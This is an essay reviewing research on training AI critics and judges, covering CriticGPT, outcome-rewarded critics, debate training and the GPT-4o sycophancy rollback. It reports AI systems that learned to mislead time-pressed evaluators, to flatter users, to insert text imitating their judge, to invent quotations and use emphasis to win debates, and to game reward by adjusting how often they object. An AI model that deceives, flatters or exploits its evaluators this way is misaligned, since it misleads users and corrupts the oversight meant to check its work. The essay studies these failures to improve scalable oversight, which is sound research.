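The rise from 27% to 45% is good evidence of actual usefulness, because the answer was known. But the figures also imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The lower ratings are harder to interpret, because labelers may have judged the AI-written summaries more accurately after reading the critiques, or may only have become harsher.

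A more direct test had given a weaker result. Labelers chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers compared their choices with those of five people working without help. Critiques written by people made the choices significantly more accurate. The model's critiques produced only small improvements, "within noise", so the team dropped this design. The benefit from human critiques suggests that the test could detect good help. However, five unaided people can all miss the same flaw, and a labeler who noticed it with the AI's help would then have been marked wrong. The task also left little room for help to improve accuracy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people find summaries fairly easy to evaluate and need only about ten minutes for each.

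The study also tested the helpfulness score itself, with mixed results. People judging summaries by the severity of a single critique did better when that critique was the highest-scoring of eight than when it was unselected. This supports the simple model of selection, in which even an imperfect rating picks out better critiques. But when Saunders and colleagues used the scores alone to tell honest summaries from misleading ones, the scores were less accurate than the model's direct prediction of whether a summary had flaws. Generating more critiques and taking the highest score narrowed the gap but seemed unlikely to close it.

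The researchers suspect the score favored nitpicks. In one example, the model corrected "principals" to "principles", and a labeler marked this as helpful. The correction is right, but it is almost no help in judging whether the summary is accurate.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, ratings had become the main training signal. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained CriticGPT to review code:

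1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT and adds a subtle bug. In one example, a function should create several separate lists. The contractor changes it to create one list and refer to it several times, so that editing any of the lists changes them all.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. They also check that an existing AI critic misses it in at least one of three attempts, and otherwise try to make it subtler.
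3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the code, three by AI models and one based on their own description. They rate from 1 to 7 whether each critique found the planted bug, covered all severe problems, included a nitpick, included an invented problem, and was concise. They also rate how good it is overall compared with the others.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ranking.
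5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic so that it writes critiques to which the reward model gives high scores.

The version of CriticGPT in most of the experiments also used the reward model after training. It produced 28 candidate critiques of each answer and picked the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of issues raised

A larger λ favors critiques that raise more issues. OpenAI could therefore make the critic more or less thorough without retraining it.

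The training target was the contractors' overall rating, so the planted bug influenced the critic only through their opinions. OpenAI told contractors to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks, so their ratings reflected more than what they happened to like.

### What the planted bug adds to a rating

McAleese and colleagues describe problems with having people rate critiques of ordinary code. Style affects raters' preferences, and raters may be unable to check an obscure claim or notice an important problem that every critique missed. Much of the code also has no severe problem to find. Planting a bug guarantees that there is one and that the rater knows what it is.

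Raters agreed most about whether a critique had found the planted bug, and less about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or invented a problem. When they compared two critiques of ordinary, low-rated code with no bug description to refer to, they often disagreed about which was better overall. They agreed significantly more on that question when the code contained a planted bug and they could read a description of it.

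The added agreement probably reflects greater accuracy, because the raters were agreeing about a fact that OpenAI knew. But the raters knew of only one fault. If a critique found the planted bug and also included a plausible false complaint, the bug description would not help them spot the false complaint.

The team also trained critics using only ratings of critiques of unmodified code. These critics performed much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among the raters produced a poor reward model. Their evidence is limited because GPT-4, rather than people, judged these critics. Leaving out the planted bugs also removed most of the training data and much of the seriously flawed code, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from telling raters about the bugs. A cleaner test would use the same buggy programs throughout and tell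 only half of the raters about the bugs.

Even though they knew the answer, contractors usually rated their own critiques more highly than independent raters did, although they occasionally judged an AI critique more helpful or comprehensive than their own. OpenAI did not let contractors rate their own critiques when it evaluated CriticGPT, but the training data included these inflated ratings.

Contractors' critiques of the altered code averaged 126 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 310 for the AI critiques. If contractors favored their own critiques, the reward model could have learned to favor short ones. Training did make the critic more concise. At matching search settings, it raised two to five issues on average, compared with four to seven for ChatGPT. The instruction to value conciseness may explain this just as well. Either way, training on ratings does not always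 produce padding, even though the NeurIPS reviewers gave padded reviews higher scores.

### Preferences, bugs found and false alarms

To test CriticGPT on naturally occurring bugs, the researchers used ChatGPT code in which an earlier rater had found a clear problem. New raters saw a description of that problem and compared critiques without knowing who had written them.

| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first |
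|---|---|
| CriticGPT and a contractor | 62.8% |
| Contractor helped by CriticGPT and an unaided contractor | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% |

These preferences are unlikely to be due to chance, and they are more trustworthy than most because the raters knew about at least one real bug. However, a person had already caught every bug in the set, so it included none of the bugs that raters miss, which are the ones where a critic is most valuable.

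OpenAI's announcement states that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This refers to the second row of the table, so "outperform" means that another trainer preferred their critiques, not that they judged the code correctly more often.

Tests with planted bugs are a more objective measure. CriticGPT and ChatGPT both found many more of these bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries and the difficulty of some of the bugs. CriticGPT had also been trained on planted bugs. It learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them, so its performance on them overstates how well it would do on natural bugs.

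The number of bugs a critic finds on its own doesn't show whether it helps people. The closest evidence is that contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive critiques than unaided contractors. These assisted critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer false and trivial complaints. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mostly by filtering.

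Contractors did not filter out all of CriticGPT's mistakes. Critiques by assisted contractors contained more invented problems and nitpicks than those by unaided contractors. OpenAI also reports that trainers sometimes label an answer wrongly after reading about a bug that doesn't exist, but does not say how often. Without that rate, nobody can calculate the second part of the sum for accuracy, the change when the AI is wrong.

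This makes it hard to choose λ. Critiques that make more claims are more likely to mention the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could measure this trade-off, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the results, which was too expensive. They assumed instead that finding more bugs would lead to better labels and a better model. They note that this might be false because a critic can remove some human biases while adding consistent biases of its own.

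### Answers that someone had rated flawless

The researchers then ran the critic on a large set of ChatGPT answers, most of them not involving code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Different raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

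The gap between 24% and 6% does not by itself show a fourfold improvement in finding serious problems, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. Suppose 6% of all these answers were clearly bad, and the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, including every bad one. Then 24% of the flagged answers would be bad, and unaided reviewers could have identified them just as well. The critic would have been useful for choosing which answers to check again, but the text of its critiques would have added nothing.

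The explanation is probably a mixture. A critique that names a problem should help a reviewer who would otherwise miss it, but it could also persuade a reviewer to mark down a good answer. Randomly hiding the critiques from half the reviewers of flagged answers would separate the effect of the text from the effect of selection. Checking the verdicts against reference answers would show whether the lower ratings were correct.

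The reward model also helped the team choose which answers to recheck. When the team prioritized answers whose critiques the model scored highly, reviewers were more likely to find a problem, and the critiques contained fewer invented problems. The predicted ratings therefore gave some indication of whether a critique was right, even outside coding tasks.

### Choosing the program that works

OpenAI's most direct test of accuracy used programming-contest problems, where automated tests could check whether a solution worked. The researchers paired a working program with a failing one and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code. Some saw an AI critique of each program. The critiques helped slightly on average, but the effect was not statistically significant.

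McAleese and colleagues suspect that they used too little computation for the critic. They had ChatGPT generate many solutions to very hard problems to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart. The critic got only one attempt at each program and generally could not find the bugs. It was also an early version that did not search through several candidate critiques.

More attempts might have helped. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a 2025 study in which Zeng and colleagues examined 1,000 proposed code changes and found that combining several AI reviews raised F1 by up to 43.67%. F1 is higher when an AI finds more of the real problems and raises fewer false ones.

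 The study scored the AI reviews themselves, so it leaves open whether people would have picked the working program more often.

The null result can't show that ratings are a bad training target, even though raters liked CriticGPT's critiques and critiques did not help here. If none of the critiques identifies the bug, even a perfect rater can't select one that does. McAleese and colleagues also don't report how helpful the contractors found these particular critiques, and they did not compare the critic with one trained in another way.

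Testing the ratings would require several critics with different average ratings, all tried on the same pairs of programs. The null result does show that people can prefer a critic on everyday code even if it is of little use on much harder code. Contractors' unaided accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so a better critic had plenty of room to help.

### Training on approval in general

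Critics are a small part of what companies train on human approval, and evidence about other models helps show when this training goes wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. After training, evaluators working under time limits approved of the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the output was hardly more often correct. The evaluators' error rate also rose, from 31.3% to 45.7% for programs.

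The result may depend on flaws in the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning, and more than 85% of the questions could not be answered from that part alone. It could therefore learn to give convincing answers, but had little chance of learning to give correct ones.

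Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training setups with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. Wen's team defended the limited information as realistic, because people who judge AI answers often lack time to read a long source.

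Both positions fit what OpenAI found with planted bugs: approval is a much better training signal when whoever gives it can check the work.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

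The ratings were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Designers of critics can learn more from the tests before the release. A small group of users tried the new model and appeared to like it, while some expert testers thought its behavior felt "slightly off". OpenAI followed the users' judgment. It had trained the model partly on users' approval, so testing for that approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, and it had no separate test for sycophancy.

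A critic could fail in the same way by confirming whatever the evaluator already thinks. Evaluators might rate it highly both during training and in a trial before release. Researchers would have to compare the evaluators' verdicts with known answers to discover that the critic had stopped correcting them.

### What developers have done since

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it planned to give similar critics to the people who label its training data. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the research shaped their later methods but that CriticGPT itself "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its successor, a code reviewer within the coding system Codex, can search a whole codebase and run programs, whereas CriticGPT was given only short pieces of code.

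Trębacz and colleagues also changed what they wanted from a critique. They aim for comments that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 70% chance of being right, would save 60 minutes of later work, takes 10 minutes to check, and wastes another 20 if it is wrong. Its expected value is 42 − 10 − 6, or 26 minutes. A comment about a typo that is 95% likely to be right, saves 2 minutes, takes 3 to check, and wastes the same 20 if wrong loses about 2 minutes on average. These invented numbers show how a correct comment can be worse than no comment. For this reason, the team accepted a reviewer that finds somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms.

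How sensitive a critic should be depends on who uses its critiques. An automated check that scores code during training can be oversensitive, because no developer has to read its output. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat training a reviewer for people as a separate task. A single helpfulness rating would hide the difference between these uses.

More than 80% of developers' reactions to the new reviewer's comments are positive, and authors at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of its comments. The company also reports that fewer approved changes later need bug fixes. This is a more direct measure of actual usefulness than either percentage, but the team gives no figures for it and describes no comparison group.

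Ratings remain difficult to collect even from experts. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, says that experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer found it very hard to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs. She had the same trouble with her own code, and several times she thought a comment was wrong but realized after an hour of investigation that it was right. A quick rating would have taught the critic not to make those comments. She also warns that some developers now treat a review without complaints as proof that the code is safe.

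Some developers outside OpenAI have people write critiques instead of rating them. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at the chip company NVIDIA in which more than 7,000 people wrote feedback on chatbot answers, and a model then learned to imitate that feedback. This method avoids rewarding a critic for pleasing its readers, but the critic may copy the writers' mistakes.

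NVIDIA tried to limit such mistakes by collecting three to five pieces of feedback on each answer and keeping the three whose verdicts on its helpfulness agreed most. Wang and colleagues concluded from early examples that the outliers were usually wrong. But sometimes the outlier will be the only person who noticed a subtle error, and discarding such feedback removes the examples most useful for training a critic. The team tested whether the system's feedback improved chatbot answers on a benchmark that closely predicts users' votes, so the results don't show whether the feedback would help an evaluator.

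*EnGRICH* (2026) trains a model on a few human critiques and many examples that record only which of two answers was better. The model writes a critique comparing the answers and then picks one. It learns which points matter from the human critiques, and whether it picked correctly from the recorded choices. Its verdicts are therefore only as reliable as those choices.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) credits CriticGPT with showing that a critic which reports more problems also raises more false alarms. Some researchers have stopped using ratings of critiques as the reward. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) calls human annotations expensive and of uncertain quality, and rewards critiques that lead to better revisions. *ExecuCritic* (2026) relies on automated tests of code, so it can train only on tasks that have such tests.

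## Critics rewarded for what happens after the critique

An outcome reward scores a critique by what happens after someone uses it. Nobody has to say whether the critique was helpful. Researchers check instead whether the work improved, or whether the person judging it reached the right verdict. The general form is

reward = result with the critique − result without it

Suppose 4 of 10 raters correctly reject the "/safedir" code without help, while 9 of 10 others reject it after reading the objection about lookalike folders. The objection scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If only 3 of 10 reject the code after reading a critique that praises its tidy layout, that critique scores −0.1, no matter how much they liked it.

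Training can also reward a critic for the quality of the revised work. A model answers a question, reads a critique and answers again. The critique earns 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, −1 if a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 otherwise. A computer can repeat this thousands of times without human raters, so this version is much easier to train on.

Subtracting the result without a critique shows whether the best critique was better than none. It doesn't change which critique scores highest, because that result is the same for every critique of the same piece of work.

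### Why successful revision is not enough

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well revision works as a training signal. One language model answered math questions, a second criticized each answer, and the first then revised it. Training changed only the critic. In preliminary experiments on school-level word problems, the researchers tried three rewards. The first gave the critic 1 point if the revised answer was right. The second was the revised answer's score minus the original's, as in the general form. The third gave 1 point when a wrong answer was corrected but only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right.

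With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious. The answering model abandoned fewer right answers but corrected only slightly more wrong ones. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, so the answering model corrected more wrong answers but also abandoned more right ones.

An invented batch of 100 answers shows how this can happen. Suppose 66 are right, roughly the answering model's accuracy on these problems. A critic that objects to every answer gets 10 of the 34 wrong ones fixed, but 30 of the right ones become wrong. That leaves 46 right answers, so under a reward for correctness the critic scores higher if it never objects. Under the third reward, never objecting earns 66 × 0.2, or 13.2 points, while objecting to everything earns 10 + 36 × 0.2, or 17.2. Under either reward, the critic can raise its score by changing how often it objects, without learning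 which answers are wrong.

The critic's verdicts fit this explanation. Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at recognizing either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognizing the other.

Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns a point if its verdict on the original answer is correct, and the answering model's revision doesn't count. In the second, it earns a point if the revised answer is right and another 0.2 if its verdict is right, with a penalty for drifting too far from what it learned in the first stage. The table gives averages over three sets of math questions for the larger of the two main models, with 7 billion parameters.

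| Critic | Right answers after revision | Correct verdicts on original answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | not applicable |
| Trained to imitate example critiques | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| Rewarded only for revision (an earlier method, CTRL) | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Two-stage training | 70.6% | 84.6% |

The two-stage critic raised answer accuracy by 9.0 points compared with having no critic. Rewarding revision alone achieved more than half of that gain, so the two-stage method added about 4 points. It improved the critic's verdicts more, making them correct 9 points more often. The gain in answer accuracy over having no critic was more than 12 points on two of the question sets but only 2.4 on the third. On two other sets not used in training, it averaged 5.7 points.

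The order of training mattered about as much as continuing to reward correct verdicts. With a smaller model, skipping the first stage lowered final accuracy by about 1 point on one question set and 3 on another. Keeping the first stage but removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered accuracy by about the same amounts.

The improvement in verdicts is the more relevant result for an evaluator, because someone who only has to accept or reject an answer needs to know whether it is right and may never see a revision. Current models would solve most of these questions without a critic, but the same incentives would apply to harder questions.

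### Right results after bad critiques

Work can also improve by chance after an unhelpful critique. Suppose a model has picked the wrong option out of four, and a critic tells it to "check the reasoning". If the model switches to another option at random, it will pick the right one a third of the time, and the critic will then get full reward for a comment that identified no error.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, add a second check to deal with this. A weak model comments on a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revises them. The method keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct and a rubric rates the comment as relevant and useful guidance. The rubric is meant to remove comments that are vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement. It also has to catch comments that add nothing to an already correct answer, because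 the outcome check doesn't compare the revised answer with the original.

The method, called on-policy critique distillation, then trains the stronger model to give, without comments, the answers it would have given with them. It doesn't train the critic. On a test of following instructions, the stronger model's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Both checks were used throughout, so the results don't show how much the rubric added.

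Jin and colleagues also tested whether good comments help without any training. They took a comment that had turned one wrong answer into a right one and showed it to the model alongside its other attempts at the same question. Given 16 attempts per question, the model found the right answer at least once for 92.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 83.8% without comments and 83.3% with comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The researchers suggest that good comments contain guidance that transfers from one attempt to another, which may be true, but a comment that simply gave the right answer would transfer just as well.

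Lucky results are even more common when the outcome is a choice between two answers, since guessing is right half the time. *EnGRICH* tackles this with criteria drawn from human critiques. Of its 60,000 training comparisons, 12,000 come with a critique written by a person. A helper model learns from these to list the key points that a critique of a particular pair of answers should make, and then writes such lists for the other 48,000. It also marks each point as covered, missing or wrong. If a critique covers m points, misses u and gets e wrong, its score is

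score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had left out the point it got wrong, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75, so the score penalizes a false point more than an omitted one. The model being trained receives this score as a bonus only if it also picks the right answer.

When the researchers removed the bonus, accuracy on one set of comparisons fell by only one percentage point, from 77.7% to 76.7%. But the share of correct choices that came with an unreliable critique rose from 17.1% to 25.8%, a change that would be hard to notice from the choices alone. Another AI judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones, so a critique could count as unreliable for finding a real fault that people had missed.

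### Which flaws in a critique do the most damage

If reliability matters, a designer needs to know which faults in critiques to remove first. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) made critiques worse, one property at a time. In their project, trained experts criticized AI-written descriptions of short videos, and a model used the criticism to write better ones. The experts' critiques then helped train another model to describe videos, criticize descriptions and pick the better of two.

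The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro worsen the critiques before training. It made them inaccurate by replacing a true point with a false one or inventing a fault. It made them incomplete by deleting a needed correction. It made them less constructive by removing the fix, so that "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is not wearing white".

| Critiques used in training | Picked the better description | Score for own descriptions |
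|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 89.8% | 18.2 |
| Without the fix | 67.2% | 13.4 |
| Incomplete | 56.6% | 12.5 |
| Inaccurate | 47.1% | 12.1 |

Training on inaccurate critiques left the model no better at picking the better description than guessing, which would be right half the time. Critiques that had not gone through the project's final round of human checking also did harm, leading to only 73.1% correct picks. The last column measures overlap in wording with a reference description.

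False points did the most harm and missing fixes the least, roughly as one would expect in a task that involves judging rather than rewriting. This ranking is uncertain, though, because nothing ensured that the three kinds of damage to the critiques were equally severe. Inventing a fault may spoil a critique more than deleting one of several corrections. Removing the fix also removes a fact about the video (what the man is wearing), so the loss of 23 points doesn't show that evaluators need advice on improving the work. The results also may not apply to evaluators because the model learned from thousands of these critiques, whereas an evaluator usually reads one and makes a decision.

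### A reviser is not an evaluator

In all of these studies, a model either revised the work or learned from the critiques. A reward based on revision can overstate or understate a critique's usefulness to someone who has to judge the work.

Rewarding a critic for the quality of the revision can be too generous. A critic could answer the "/safedir" code with a correct version of the function. The revising model would paste it in, the tests would pass and the critic would receive the full reward. A rater would have to compare the two programs line by line to find the original's error.

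This kind of reward can also be too strict. CriticGPT's actual critique of that code leads to the right verdict, but it offers only a partial fix. If the tests covered symbolic links, the fix would fail them and the critique would receive no reward.

When a critique gives the answer, an evaluator can compare it with the work and reject whatever doesn't match. But this helps only as far as the critic is right, and it gives the evaluator little to check when the critic is wrong. The fact-checkers in the DeepMind experiment did better with quoted evidence alone than with any version that added a verdict. Researchers could test whether a critique offers more than an answer by showing some evaluators the full critique and others only the critic's answer. If both groups are equally accurate, the reasoning didn't help.

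A model can also work through thirty comments without getting tired or annoyed, whereas a person might not. Joshi and colleagues found that whether an explanation helps another model only weakly predicts whether it helps people.

### Rewarding the judge's accuracy

The obvious remedy is to reward the critic when the critique's reader reaches the right verdict. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this at Google DeepMind on hard math problems with known answers. They trained a critic to comment on one model's solutions, which stayed fixed, and a weaker model read the comments and judged the solutions. To earn the reward, the critic had to defend right solutions as well as expose wrong ones.

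The critic improved, but slowly. In a separate run, the researchers rewarded it only for giving the right verdict itself, and it learned to do this reasonably well. So it could recognize wrong solutions, and the hard part was getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change, but they haven't tested either explanation.

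The experiment was a side project to their main work on debate, in which two AI systems argue and each earns a reward when the judge sides with it. This training rewards winning rather than accuracy, so it doesn't require knowing the right answers. The hope is that the truth is easier to defend, so judges will become more accurate as debaters get better.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found some early support for this. Its debaters argued about short stories, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Training the debaters to win made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a single model to argue for an assigned answer, with no opponent, produced no such gain.

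The debaters had learned to quote the story about twice as much as before, while the unopposed model tended to quote less and repeat itself. Rebuttals seem to have mattered little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two separate one-sided arguments. Accuracy was 68% after just one argument, so much of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both answers. The raters in the DeepMind fact-checking study gained nothing from opposing arguments, but they could look things up for themselves.

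In the newer DeepMind work, one model solved math problems and a critic argued that the solutions were wrong. With this debate setup, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% when the solver trained on the judge's approval alone and 77.3% when it trained on the right answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text that imitated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every solution, while its accuracy fell.

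A judge still has to be able to use the criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles, without training any of the models. Adding a critic improved a balanced measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 points in three pairings. It made no detectable difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

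The judges in those two pairings also checked less themselves when they had a critic. One of them verified the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Tufano's code reviewers may also have checked less when they started from an AI's list. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues sensibly propose testing whether a critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before anyone deploys it. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

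None of these three studies used people as judges. Arnesen and colleagues came closest by fine-tuning their judge on human verdicts about earlier debates. Kenton and colleagues cite older experiments with human judges, in which short debates between people didn't significantly improve accuracy. Later work found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Shu and colleagues' experiment with hints for spotting AI-written posts is still the better evidence about people.

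### Critics that learn to persuade one judge

Critics can exploit a judge as well as inform it. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, the critic's comments grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. The researchers had to limit comments to between 50 and 150 words, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. They think a critic trained through debate will exploit its judge unless something restrains it.

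With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the question, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis, even in short comments. Its instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning outweighed them.

Rewarding accuracy removes the critic's incentive to argue for false verdicts but leaves its incentive to be persuasive. If the critic is nearly always right during training, anything that makes the judge more likely to defer to it will raise the reward. Suppose an emphatic tone raises the judge's accuracy by 10 points when the critic is right and lowers it by 40 when the critic is wrong. If the critic is right 95% of the time in training, the tone raises average accuracy by 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 points. On harder work where the critic is right 75% of the time, the same tone lowers it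 by 2.5 points. Training should therefore include plenty of problems on which the critic is wrong.

Testing a critic on a different judge can also reveal tricks that work only on the training judge. Arnesen and colleagues checked whether the versions of their models that convinced the training judge also convinced another one. The correlation between the two judges' results was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for models trained to persuade without an opponent, which suggests that the latter had partly learned the quirks of a single judge.

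### What human judgments would cost

Rewarding critics for human accuracy requires work with known answers, which is scarcest where critics would be most valuable. If a company already has the answers, it can often train its main model on them directly, without a critic. Training a critic might still be useful if its skill carries over to work without known answers. Xi and colleagues' study found encouraging gains on unfamiliar math questions, but research plans are very different from math questions. Planting errors is an easy way to create known answers, although CriticGPT learned to overlook kinds of bug that people rarely planted.

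Human verdicts are also noisy. Suppose evaluators reach the right verdict 70% of the time with one critique and 60% of the time with another. If one evaluator uses each critique, the better critique scores higher 28% of the time and lower 18% of the time, and otherwise they tie. With eight evaluators per critique, the better one scores higher 57% of the time but still scores lower about a quarter of the time.

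Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts per critique, which is practical when the judge is a small model. OpenAI's contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program out of two. At that pace, eight human verdicts on each of 10,000 critiques would take about 27,000 hours. One verdict per critique would take about 3,300 hours. Much of the noise would average out over the training run, but the critic would learn less from each critique.

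Ratings are cheaper than measurements of accuracy, partly because one person can compare several critiques of the same work, as OpenAI's contractors did with four at a time. Someone who has judged a piece of code with one critique can't judge it afresh with another, so measuring accuracy takes a new person for each critique. A company can save money by only occasionally having people judge work without a critique, to check that the critic helps. It doesn't need their verdicts to choose between critiques of the same work.

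A simulated evaluator, like the one Shu and colleagues trained on human judgments, is a possible compromise because it can score new critiques without taking up anyone's time. But a critic can learn to exploit a simulator just as it can exploit a reward model, so the company would have to keep collecting human judgments of the critic's newest work. Some of these should come from people whose judgments weren't used to train the simulator, for the same reason that Arnesen and colleagues tried a second judge.
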